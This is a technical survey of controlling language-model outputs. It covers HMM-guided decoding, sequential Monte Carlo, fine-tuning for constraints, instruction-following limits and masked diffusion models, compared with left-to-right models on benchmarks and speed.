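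Even an HMM of that size keeps little information about the text so far. It carries forward only its current hidden state, which with 32,768 possible states is at most 15 bits. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" should have made "season" much less likely to come next, but an HMM's predictions hardly changed. The paper's method, LTLA, uses the language model's internal state to estimate which hidden state the HMM should be in. This cut the HMM's perplexity by 60% on the next token and by 10–15% over whole continuations.

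They also compared ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. DPO, one of the methods in the comparison, trains the model itself on pairs of better and worse texts. Diversity is the share of word pairs that are distinct, and time is relative to GPT-2 alone:

| Method | Maximum toxicity | Diversity | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.385 | 0.87 | 25.6 | 1 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.86 | 32.6 | 40 |
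| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.84 | 60.0 | 2–3 |
| FUDGE | 0.302 | 0.78 | 13.0 | not reported |
| DPO | 0.180 | 0.76 | 21.6 | not reported |
| Ordinary HMM | 0.163 | 0.85 | 29.8 | not reported |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.85 | 29.8 | 1.14 |

LTLA produced the least toxic text and took only 14% longer than GPT-2 alone, but it barely improved on the ordinary HMM. The low perplexities of FUDGE and DPO don't necessarily mean their text is better, because repetitive text is also easy to predict.

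Finite automata can't check brackets nested to unlimited depth, because they can track only a fixed set of situations and the check requires remembering every open bracket. Most programming languages have this kind of nesting. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* gives the automaton a stack, a list that lets it add items and remove the latest one. It shows that a program can still compute an HMM's continuation probabilities in polynomial time. With Ctrl-G, memory use and computing time for brackets grew exponentially with the length of the text. The new method has so far been tested only on strings of brackets with very small HMMs. Language models also often split text into tokens that don't match those in a programming language's grammar.

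### Keeping several partial texts

Sequential Monte Carlo works with the language model directly. The program keeps N partial texts, each with a weight that starts at 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each partial text by one token, drawn from the tokens that the mask allows.
2. Multiply its weight by the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. If another check scores partial texts, multiply by the change in that score too.
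3. Draw N partial texts from the current ones in proportion to their weights, with repeats allowed, and give them all equal weights.

The earlier example with first tokens A and B shows how this corrects the bias of masking. Of ten partial texts, about nine start with A and one with B. If the next token completes the text, each text starting with A has a weight of 0.01, the total probability of its valid endings, so the nine together have a weight of 0.09. The text starting with B has a weight of 1. The third step therefore picks B with probability 1/1.09, or 92%, as exact conditioning requires. But there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the ten starts with B, and then the method can't produce a text that does. With 50 partial texts, that chance falls to 0.5%.

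Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) report in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* that their method takes about as much computation as beam search. It works best when promising partial texts get high weights early. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) therefore trains a function to estimate the outcome from a partial text, as FUDGE does.

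Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, used checks that would be too slow to run on every possible token, such as running an unfinished program to see if it crashes. They kept ten partial texts. The scores are accuracy in percent, except for molecules, where they measure how drug-like the designs are on a scale from 0 to 100:

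| Task | Model alone | Masking | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a planning goal formally | 6.3 | 8.6 | 41.9 |
| Designing molecules | 13.2 | 18.9 | 57.7 |
| Data science programs | 21.3 | not used | 40.7 |
| Database queries | 53.1 | 55.9 | 62.0 |

In three of the four tasks, small models using the method outperformed models more than eight times larger. Much of the gain came from the extra checks, which gave the system information the model alone did not have. For planning goals, the check used a correct plan. Correcting the bias of masking helped only modestly, so that bias may be less serious for code than for prose. The extra checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the language model had to process ten texts instead of one.

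### When a valid output is useless

An output can meet every formal rule and still fail at its purpose. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, had Llama 3 8B write plans for 342 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated household. The simulator checked whether each plan could run to the end and whether it achieved the goal:

| Method | Plans that ran (%) | Goals achieved (%) |
|---|---|---|
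| Llama 3 8B alone | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Masking for correct format only | 97.3 | 1.4 |
| Masking for format, physical rules and goal | 87.5 | 81.7 |
| Searching the permitted actions without a language model | 93.1 | 83.8 |
| Meta-Ctrl | 97.7 | 90.4 |

When masking enforced only the format, almost every plan ran, but almost none did anything useful. The program always chose the most probable allowed token, which led the model toward the shortest well-formed plan.

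Meta-Ctrl adds automata for the goal and for physical rules, such as that the robot can't put a plate in a closed dishwasher. It also uses an HMM to estimate how likely each action is to lead to a valid plan. A single automaton for both the format and the rules would have needed 107 terabytes of memory for a typical task. Meta-Ctrl instead checks the format token by token and the rules action by action, which takes 1.6 gigabytes.

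Most of the improvement comes from writing down the rules and the goal, since a search without a language model achieved 83.8% of the goals. Looking ahead added nearly nine percentage points over masking with the same rules. An untrained HMM that treated all actions as equally likely did just as well, at 90.7%. Some tasks require actions that the language model almost never writes, such as plugging something in, and an HMM trained to imitate the model assigns these actions almost no probability.

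In BEHAVIOR, another simulator, the share of plans that ran rose from 16% to 89%, but the share that achieved their goal rose only from 10% to 34%. The prompts there gave less information about the objects, so the researchers wrote rules to make up for it. The method guarantees only that plans follow the written rules, and these wrongly excluded 17% of the benchmark's correct plans.

### Changing the model

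Developers can also train a model so that a difficult condition becomes part of the prompt. In fill-in-the-middle training, a program cuts each training text into a beginning, a middle and an end, marks the pieces and moves the middle to the back. "So long and thanks for all" might become "So long", "for all", "and thanks". The model trains on this with the usual next-token loss, part of which is

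−log P(middle | beginning, end)

The end of the text now comes before the words that have to lead up to it, so the model can write the middle without estimating a continuation probability, using the usual amount of computation per token. However, the middle may not join up with the end, and the training helps only with filling in missing passages.

Zhang and colleagues compared Ctrl-G with a small model trained to fill gaps in stories. With 13% of the text missing, the two did about equally well. With 40% missing, Ctrl-G's stories were closer to the originals, scoring 57.2 on BLEU against the trained model's 53.8. The trained model had been trained on stories with about 15% missing, so this kind of training may not carry over well to stories with more text missing.

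Instruction tuning does the same for conditions that people can put into words, by teaching the model to continue from a request. The reinforcement learning that follows usually combines the reward with a penalty for drifting from the earlier model. If P is the earlier model, Q the new one and r(y) the reward for text y, training maximizes

J(Q) = average of r(y) over texts from Q − β KL(Q ‖ P)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best Q, define

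P*(y) = P(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log [P*(y)/P(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into J makes P cancel out:

J(Q) = β log Z − β KL(Q ‖ P*)

Training can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when Q equals P*. The ideal result is therefore P*, the earlier model reweighted by the reward. Blondel and colleagues describe this energy-based form.

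Exact conditioning is the extreme case, in which a text that fails the condition has a reward of minus infinity. A finite reward R for meeting the condition multiplies the odds of meeting it by exp(R/β). Raising the share of texts with "amazing" from 1 in 435 to 99% would mean multiplying the odds by about 43,000, which requires a reward of 10.7β. Training also never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero, so fine-tuning alone can't guarantee any strict condition, as Kim and colleagues point out.

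A trained model can also lose variety. Suppose P* gives eight good answers equal probability, and Q always gives the same one. J is then only β log 8, or about 2.1β, lower for Q than for P*, whereas maximum likelihood would penalize the seven missing answers without limit. The target P* can also be narrow. If β is 0.1 and two answers were originally equally likely, the one whose reward is higher by 1 becomes about 22,000 times more likely than the other.

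DPO aims for the same P* without a separate reward model, and in the toxicity comparison it reduced diversity from 0.87 to 0.76. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, trained their copy to minimize KL(g ‖ a′), which, like maximum likelihood, heavily penalizes leaving out answers. The copy's accepted texts scored 0.342 on a measure of how much the texts repeat one another's word pairs, close to the 0.315 of exact conditioning. Texts obtained by prompting the original model for "amazing" and keeping only those that contained it scored 0.438.

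### How much can a prompt control?

Asking in the prompt usually works for a single loose request. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), when asked to, all seven models tested avoided contradictions more than 99% of the time and varied their sentence length in 87% to over 99% of responses. Another language model judged the responses, so these figures are less certain than those from tests that a program can check.

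Requirements on position and length are harder to meet. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, tested whether models could start a specified paragraph with a given word. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each succeeded 82% of the time, and the much smaller Ministral 8B 11%. On word-count requests, Llama 3.3 70B scored highest of the 20 models at 75%, while Claude scored only 60%. A large model can supply the required word when it reaches the right paragraph, but to meet a word limit it has to keep track of how much it has written throughout.

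*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested 13 models with six ways of asking for the same exact number of words, and found that success also depended on the wording. One wording reduced success at meeting exact counts and including required keywords more than at staying within a range of 8 to 12 words.

Models fail more often when they are given several instructions at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gave 15 models up to 12 instructions at a time and checked every response with a program. The strongest model's success rate fell below 50% at seven instructions, and 12 of the models fell below 50% at three or fewer. If failures were independent, a model that followed each instruction 91% of the time would follow all seven only about half the time. Models also became worse at individual instructions as the number grew, especially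 those about structure, which they have to keep track of throughout the response.

Larger models still have these problems. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* tested whether four open models, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, could write a short string of correctly nested brackets of two types. All four did worse with unusual combinations, such as angle and curly brackets, than with round and square brackets, although the nesting rule is the same. GPT-4 similarly did worse on the rarer of two equally simple ciphers.

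## Do models without a fixed order do better?

It is hard to make a left-to-right model end a sentence with "love" because it writes that word last. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, in no fixed order, so it can place "love" first and write the rest around it. This freedom could also help with planning, and with facts that a model has read in only one direction. So far the benefits are clearest on puzzles. On ordinary reasoning, the diffusion models of 2026 compete mainly on speed.

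### Learning to fill any gap

Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe iLLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. For each training text, the program picks a number t between 0 and 1 at random and hides each token with probability t. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones, on both sides of each gap. The loss is

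L(θ) = average of (1/t) × Σ −log P_θ(xᵢ | visible tokens), summed over the hidden positions i

BERT's training also hides tokens, but always about 15% of them. Because t varies, iLLaDA is trained on texts with anywhere from one token to every token hidden, which it needs to generate text from scratch.

This loss is closely related to the chain rule. Take a text of two tokens. The program hides both with probability t², and hides only the first with probability t(1 − t). Dividing by t and averaging over all values of t gives every possible prediction a weight of 1/2, so the loss is

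L = ½ [−log P(x₁) − log P(x₂ | x₁)] + ½ [−log P(x₂) − log P(x₁ | x₂)]

The first bracket is the loss of a left-to-right model, and the second is the loss of a right-to-left one. For a longer text of n tokens, the loss is likewise an average over all n! orders, much like XLNet's random orders.

Learning to predict tokens in every order is harder than learning to predict them in one. In a text of ten tokens, a left-to-right model predicts each token from one set, the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model may have to predict the same token from any of the 2⁹ = 512 subsets of the other nine. Some of those predictions are infeasible, such as recovering the primes from their product in the earlier factoring example.

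To generate text, iLLaDA adds a block of hidden tokens after the prompt and predicts all of them. It keeps the predictions with the highest probability, leaves the others hidden, and repeats until the block is complete. If the block contains an end token, iLLaDA stops. Otherwise, it adds another block.

### Filling two gaps at once

Diffusion models can be fast because they fill several positions in one step. However, the network produces a separate distribution for each position, and the program draws from each one without regard to the others. In the miniature language from the start of the report, the first word is "hot" with probability 0.6 and the second is "tea" with probability 0.7. Filling both positions at once gives "cold soup" a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, although that phrase never occurs:

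| Phrase | One word at a time | Both words at once |
|---|---|---|
| hot tea | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| hot soup | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| cold tea | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| cold soup | 0 | 0.12 |

The network's probabilities are all correct here, so better training wouldn't remove the error. The two words have entropies of 0.97 and 0.88 bits, which add up to 1.85, but the phrase has an entropy of only 1.57. The difference, 0.28 bits, is the information each word carries about the other. It is also the KL divergence from the true distribution to the one in the last column.

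This suggests that a program can safely fill several gaps together when it is already almost certain of each word. Such a word can't carry much information about its neighbors, so drawing it independently causes little error. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma follows this principle, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). At each step, it accepts tokens in order of increasing entropy until their total entropy exceeds a small limit. It replaces the rest with random tokens and tries again. A program can avoid the error completely by filling one position per step, but then it needs as many steps as a left-to-right model.

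### Blocks, random tokens and continuous noise

Most current systems put back some of the fixed order. In block diffusion, the model writes blocks from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block:

P(text) = P(block 1) × P(block 2 | block 1) × P(block 3 | blocks 1 and 2) × …

Block diffusion is the same as ordinary left-to-right generation when each block is one token, and the same as full diffusion when a single block covers the whole text. DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens. It can't change a finished block, so a long chain of thought still proceeds mostly from beginning to end.

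DiffusionGemma starts each block from random tokens rather than hidden ones. It can therefore revise tokens it accepted in earlier steps, whereas iLLaDA's sampler keeps every token it reveals.

Continuous diffusion, the method behind many image generators, represents each token as a list of numbers. Training adds random noise to these numbers, and the network learns to remove it. The program must finally turn the numbers back into tokens, and the result may be nonsense if the numbers are too far from those of any real token. Dieleman says this approach almost disappeared from language research after 2023 but returned in 2026.

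### Why diffusion models are good at puzzles

The strongest evidence for diffusion comes from small models trained on a single kind of puzzle. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, compared both kinds of model on the number puzzle Countdown. The scores are percentages of puzzles solved:

| Model | Parameters | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, trained from scratch | 85 million | 45.8 | 5.1 |
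| Left-to-right, trained on written searches | 250 million | 54.2 | not reported |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 13 billion | 51.1 | 7.4 |
| Diffusion | 6 million | 52.0 | 27.0 |
| Diffusion | 85 million | 91.5 | 46.6 |

On Sudoku, the diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved every test puzzle, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama solved about a third.

The left-to-right models' mistakes look like failures of lookahead. One model, asked to make 87 from 16, 4, 40 and 51, wrote 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, then 11 + 64 = 87. The first two equations are correct, but 11 and 64 cannot make 87, so the model reached the target only by writing a false last equation. Ye and colleagues call this "the regretful compromise". The last equation was wrong in 48.9% of the left-to-right model's answers, compared with 0.2% for the first.

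Most of the diffusion model's success seems to come from training rather than from its flexible writing order. It solved 91.5% of the four-number puzzles when it filled in the most certain tokens first, and 85.6% when it filled them in random order. When it filled every position in a single step, where no order is involved, it still solved 75%, compared with 45.8% for the left-to-right model of the same size.

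Ye and colleagues attribute this to the variety of gaps the model fills in training. A diffusion model sometimes has to predict a hard token with several later ones visible, and sometimes with none. The visible tokens make the prediction easier, and what the model learns from the easy cases carries over to the hard ones. Frydenlund gave a similar explanation for why small changes to training made the path-star puzzle learnable. Ye and colleagues also designed a path-finding task in which writing the answer backwards would not help. After 50,000 training examples, the diffusion model was correct at every distance. Left-to-right models of up to 1.5 billion parameters could not learn the longer distances from the same data, but a fine-tuned Llama with 7 billion parameters could. So the left-to-right order made the task much harder to learn, but not impossible.

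Not every diffusion model is good at puzzles. In its developers' test, DiffusionGemma solved none of the Sudokus before they fine-tuned it on such puzzles and 84.4% afterward. Diffusion also doesn't help on every artificial task. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* reports that left-to-right models learned to work out a linear rule from numerical examples, while standard masked diffusion models failed to learn this reliably. On path-finding, where diffusion has an advantage, results varied widely during training.

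The same paper proposes a compromise called Jigsaw, which writes from left to right within each block but chooses the order of the blocks, starting with the one it is most certain about. Jigsaw learned the linear rule as stably as a left-to-right model and still did well on Sudoku. The best order apparently depends on the structure of the task, and a model may need a fixed order at one scale while choosing its own at another.

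### Does free order help with ordinary reasoning?

A diffusion model can correct an answer using reasoning that comes after it in the same block. DiffusionGemma's developers asked for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Gemma 4, the left-to-right model they had built DiffusionGemma from, wrote −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma's top choice was also −1 in its first step, then −15, and it settled on −25 as it developed the reasoning below. The developers chose this single example and had switched off both models' chain of thought. A left-to-right model that does its reasoning first doesn't need to revise the answer.

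Writing everything at once also has a drawback for reasoning, since each step of an argument depends on the one before. St Sauver (2026), in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, tested whether a plan would help. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a left-to-right model, wrote a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem, without having received the correct answer. St Sauver then added the plan to the prompts of two models with 8 billion parameters. LLaDA, iLLaDA's predecessor, is a diffusion model, and Llama 3.1 writes from left to right. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

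| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with plan | Llama | Llama with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 | 87.7 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 35.8 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 49.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.2 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 47.0 |

On two of the three tests, the diffusion model gained much more. To check whether this was only because weaker models have more to gain from help, St Sauver stored Llama's parameters at such low precision that its unaided score on GSM8K fell to 73.2%, slightly below LLaDA's. The plans then raised Llama's score by 7.1 points, compared with 11.6 for LLaDA. However, about 5% of the weakened model's answers with plans contained repetitive text, which lowered its score.

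The plan's content also mattered. Plans with the wrong strategy lowered LLaDA's accuracy by 16.3 points, while plans with the wrong numbers lowered it by only 1.1. LLaDA's own plans did not help, and doubling the number of diffusion steps added only 3.7 points. The results suggest LLaDA has trouble settling on an overall approach while filling in details everywhere. However, they come from one researcher and one diffusion model. The advantage disappeared on competition mathematics, and plans did not help with Sudoku, which has no natural sequence of steps.

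### Conditions on the whole text

Masked diffusion makes some global conditions easy to meet. To end a sentence with "love", a program puts the word in the last position and never hides it. To fill in a missing middle, it keeps the text on both sides visible. Training covers these cases directly, because the loss includes predictions from every combination of visible tokens. Each hidden position becomes exactly one token, so an exact length in tokens is also easy to request. But in the simplest version, the program must therefore choose the length of a gap before the model fills it.

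Conditions such as a rhyme, a cheerful tone or a syllable count do not fix any particular token. For these, diffusion models can use guidance. Let z be a noisy version of the text, as a list of numbers, and C the condition. Bayes' rule gives

∇ log P(z | C) = ∇ log P(z) + ∇ log P(C | z)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of change in z that raises a quantity fastest. The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, and a small classifier trained on noisy examples supplies the second. Each step moves z toward text that is probable and likely to meet the condition.

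P(C | z) has the same role as the continuation probability in a left-to-right model and is no easier to compute exactly. The practical advantage is that z covers the whole passage from the first step, so a program can adjust the beginning and ending together. Guidance still depends on the classifier's accuracy on noisy text, and it doesn't guarantee that the result meets the condition.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, combine guidance with left-to-right writing. Their model, STAR-LDM, builds on GPT-2 Large and has 956 million trainable parameters. It generates text in three stages:

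1. It reads the prompt from left to right and stops.
2. It starts with 768 random numbers and refines them over about 50 steps into a summary of what should come next. A classifier can guide this stage.
3. It writes the continuation from left to right, with the summary as extra input.

STAR-LDM's stories won more than 70% of coherence comparisons against stories from similar-sized models, with another language model as the judge. Guidance also let STAR-LDM control sentiment and toxicity without retraining for each attribute, and with less loss of fluency than methods designed for that purpose.

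Lovelace and colleagues tested what the summary contributes by giving the model the true summary of a passage about a visit to a carnival. This mainly raised the probability of words central to the story, such as "ring toss" and "gold fish". The summaries capture meaning but not most differences in wording, so they are better suited to controlling topic or tone than to enforcing a required last word or a fixed number of syllables.

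### Reversed facts and repeated text

A masked diffusion model should suffer less from the reversal curse. If a training sentence contains a name and a description, training sometimes hides the name and shows the description, so the model has to learn P(name | description) as well as P(description | name). Nie and colleagues cite LLaDA among the models that have shown an advantage on reversal, although similar training by Kitouni and colleagues helped only slightly on real text.

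Diffusion models have a more distinctive advantage when training text is repeated. A left-to-right model makes the same predictions each time it trains on a passage, while a diffusion model has a different set of hidden tokens to fill in nearly every time. Even a ten-token text has 1,023 ways to hide at least one token. Nie and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that found diffusion models overtaking left-to-right ones when trained many times on a limited supply of text. In one, by Jinjie Ni and colleagues, diffusion models could keep improving over 96 passes through the same billion tokens.

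Something similar happened in iLLaDA's fine-tuning. Its developers trained it for 12 passes over 25 billion tokens of instructions, and its scores on mathematics and general knowledge generally rose with more passes. They stopped at 12 because they lacked the computing power to continue. Diffusion thus offers developers with little text but ample computing power a way to get more out of that text.

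### What the freedom costs

Researchers have rarely measured how much more computation diffusion needs to predict text equally well. Dieleman reports that Plaid, a continuous diffusion model from 2023 with about a billion parameters, was 64 times less efficient to train than a left-to-right model. That number is old and concerns a different kind of diffusion, so it's a poor guide to masked diffusion in 2026. Comparisons are also awkward because a masked diffusion model's loss gives only an upper limit on −log P(text), while a left-to-right model's loss is exact.

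iLLaDA suggests that the gap has narrowed. Its developers trained it from scratch on 12 trillion tokens and compared it with Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model trained on 18 trillion:

| Test | iLLaDA, pretrained | Qwen2.5, pretrained | iLLaDA, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 74.8 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.9 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
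| MATH (competition mathematics) | 38.4 | 41.1 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.0 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 84.8 |
| Average of all tests | 63.9 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 77.1 |

After pretraining, iLLaDA and Qwen2.5 score about the same. iLLaDA's small lead depends partly on a special way of scoring multiple-choice answers, which added 0.6 points on one test and 2.3 on another. Without those gains, its lead in the average would shrink by more than half. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 is well ahead. Nie and colleagues attribute this largely to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen2.5 had. They also acknowledge that the comparison is not fully matched. Qwen2.5 is older, so iLLaDA may have benefited from better data as well as from its method.

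Generating text also takes more computation with a basic masked diffusion model. A left-to-right model with a cache processes 1,000 positions to write 1,000 tokens. A basic masked diffusion model can't reuse its earlier work, because filling any gap changes the representations everywhere else. If it fills one token per step, it processes all 1,000 positions 1,000 times. Taking 50 steps cuts this from a million positions to 50,000, but the model then fills 20 tokens at a time and risks mismatched combinations like "cold soup".

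Block diffusion lets the program store the keys and values of finished blocks. DiffusionGemma needs about 12 steps for a block of 256 tokens, plus one to store the result, so it processes each position about 13 times. But a processor that serves a single user spends most of its time reading parameters from memory, so a step that processes 256 positions takes only 3.2 times as long as a left-to-right step that processes one.

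### The same weights in two orders

DiffusionGemma allows an unusually direct comparison between diffusion and left-to-right generation. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag announced this experimental open model in *DiffusionGemma* on June 10, 2026. Google DeepMind made it by fine-tuning Gemma 4, a left-to-right model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for each token. The fine-tuning used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's training. The resulting model can write either by diffusion or from left to right with the same parameters.

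The table also includes Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model that Inception Labs released in February 2026. All the models wrote out their reasoning first:

| Test | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
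| BigBench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 48.9 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 |

DiffusionGemma generated text about seven times as fast by diffusion as it did from left to right with the same parameters, but it scored 15 points lower on competition mathematics with diffusion. Gemma 4's speed was measured with a form of speculative decoding, which the left-to-right version of DiffusionGemma did not use.

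The drop in accuracy can't come from a lack of knowledge, because the parameters are identical. But it doesn't prove that free order harms reasoning. The model had learned to write from left to right long before it learned diffusion, and its developers trained it to finish in very few steps, which sacrifices some quality for speed. It also wrote shorter answers with diffusion, averaging about 4,000 tokens compared with 5,200 from left to right. A fairer test would train one model from scratch for each method and let both reason at length.

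Mercury 2, a diffusion model from Inception Labs, did better than Gemma 4 on hard tests of competition mathematics and programming, but worse on science and general reasoning. Inception Labs has not disclosed the model's size, so outsiders can't compare it with a left-to-right model of similar size and training.

The speed advantage also depends on how many people use the model at once. Diffusion requires extra arithmetic, which the processor has spare capacity to do when there are few users. As the number of users grows, left-to-right generation fills that capacity too, and the extra arithmetic becomes a disadvantage. DiffusionGemma produced more text in total than Gemma 4 up to about 32 simultaneous requests and less beyond that, although its developers had not yet tuned it for heavy use.

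NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion models, which can also write either way, have a similar limit. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) cites NVIDIA's figure of two to eight times the output of comparable left-to-right models at comparable quality. But *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nemotron is slower than the left-to-right model it came from when it handles many simultaneous requests.

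### Diffusion drafts, left-to-right decisions

In September 2026, Sahoo and colleagues released Uno, which uses diffusion for speed and leaves the choice of words to a left-to-right model. They first trained a model with about 9 billion parameters on roughly 23 trillion tokens, using ordinary next-token prediction. They then froze it and added a small set of parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens to guess several of the frozen model's next tokens at once.

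To generate text, Uno drafts a short block in one pass, then checks it in a second pass using only the original parameters and the test from speculative decoding. The output therefore follows the left-to-right model's distribution exactly, and "cold soup" appears no more often than that model would write it. The first token of each draft comes from the original model and always passes. If the second token fails, the check replaces it, so two passes yield at least two tokens. With blocks of four, they yield at most five.

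Uno was 2.2 times as fast as its own left-to-right model for a single user, and 1.5 times as fast with 64 requests at once. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, gives the same speedups for its 7-billion-parameter version of Uno.

Sahoo and colleagues also tested Uno against the two diffusion models:

| Test | Uno | Mercury 2 | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 68.4 | not reported | 18.7 |
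| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 68.0 | 36 | 19.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 77.1 | 77 | 70.7 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 405 | 769 | 836 |
| Tokens per second, many users | 5,255 | 1,197 | 1,136 |

DiffusionGemma was slower in this test than in its developers' test, partly because this test used higher numerical precision and longer outputs. An outside tracker measured Mercury 2's speeds on different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

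Uno's lead in tool use, coding and long texts is a success for left-to-right writing, since diffusion doesn't change Uno's answers. But the models differ in size, data and post-training, so the lead doesn't isolate the effect of order. A comparison of models that all started from Qwen3 8B comes closer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model scored 76.7% when sped up with Uno's method. Three versions that other researchers converted to diffusion by changing the original parameters scored 10.0%, 14.7% and 69.6%. The best of these, I-DLM, scored slightly higher than the original on one programming test (92.2% against 89.0%), so conversion does not always reduce accuracy. Some of these scores come from the converted models' own papers, which used different test settings.

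The left-to-right check also limits Uno's quality. Diffusion models can improve a text by taking more steps than it has tokens, which a left-to-right model can't do without writing more tokens. Sahoo and colleagues point out that if these extra steps produced better text than the left-to-right model, the check would lower the quality and developers should switch it off. They have not yet tested whether the extra steps can produce better text.
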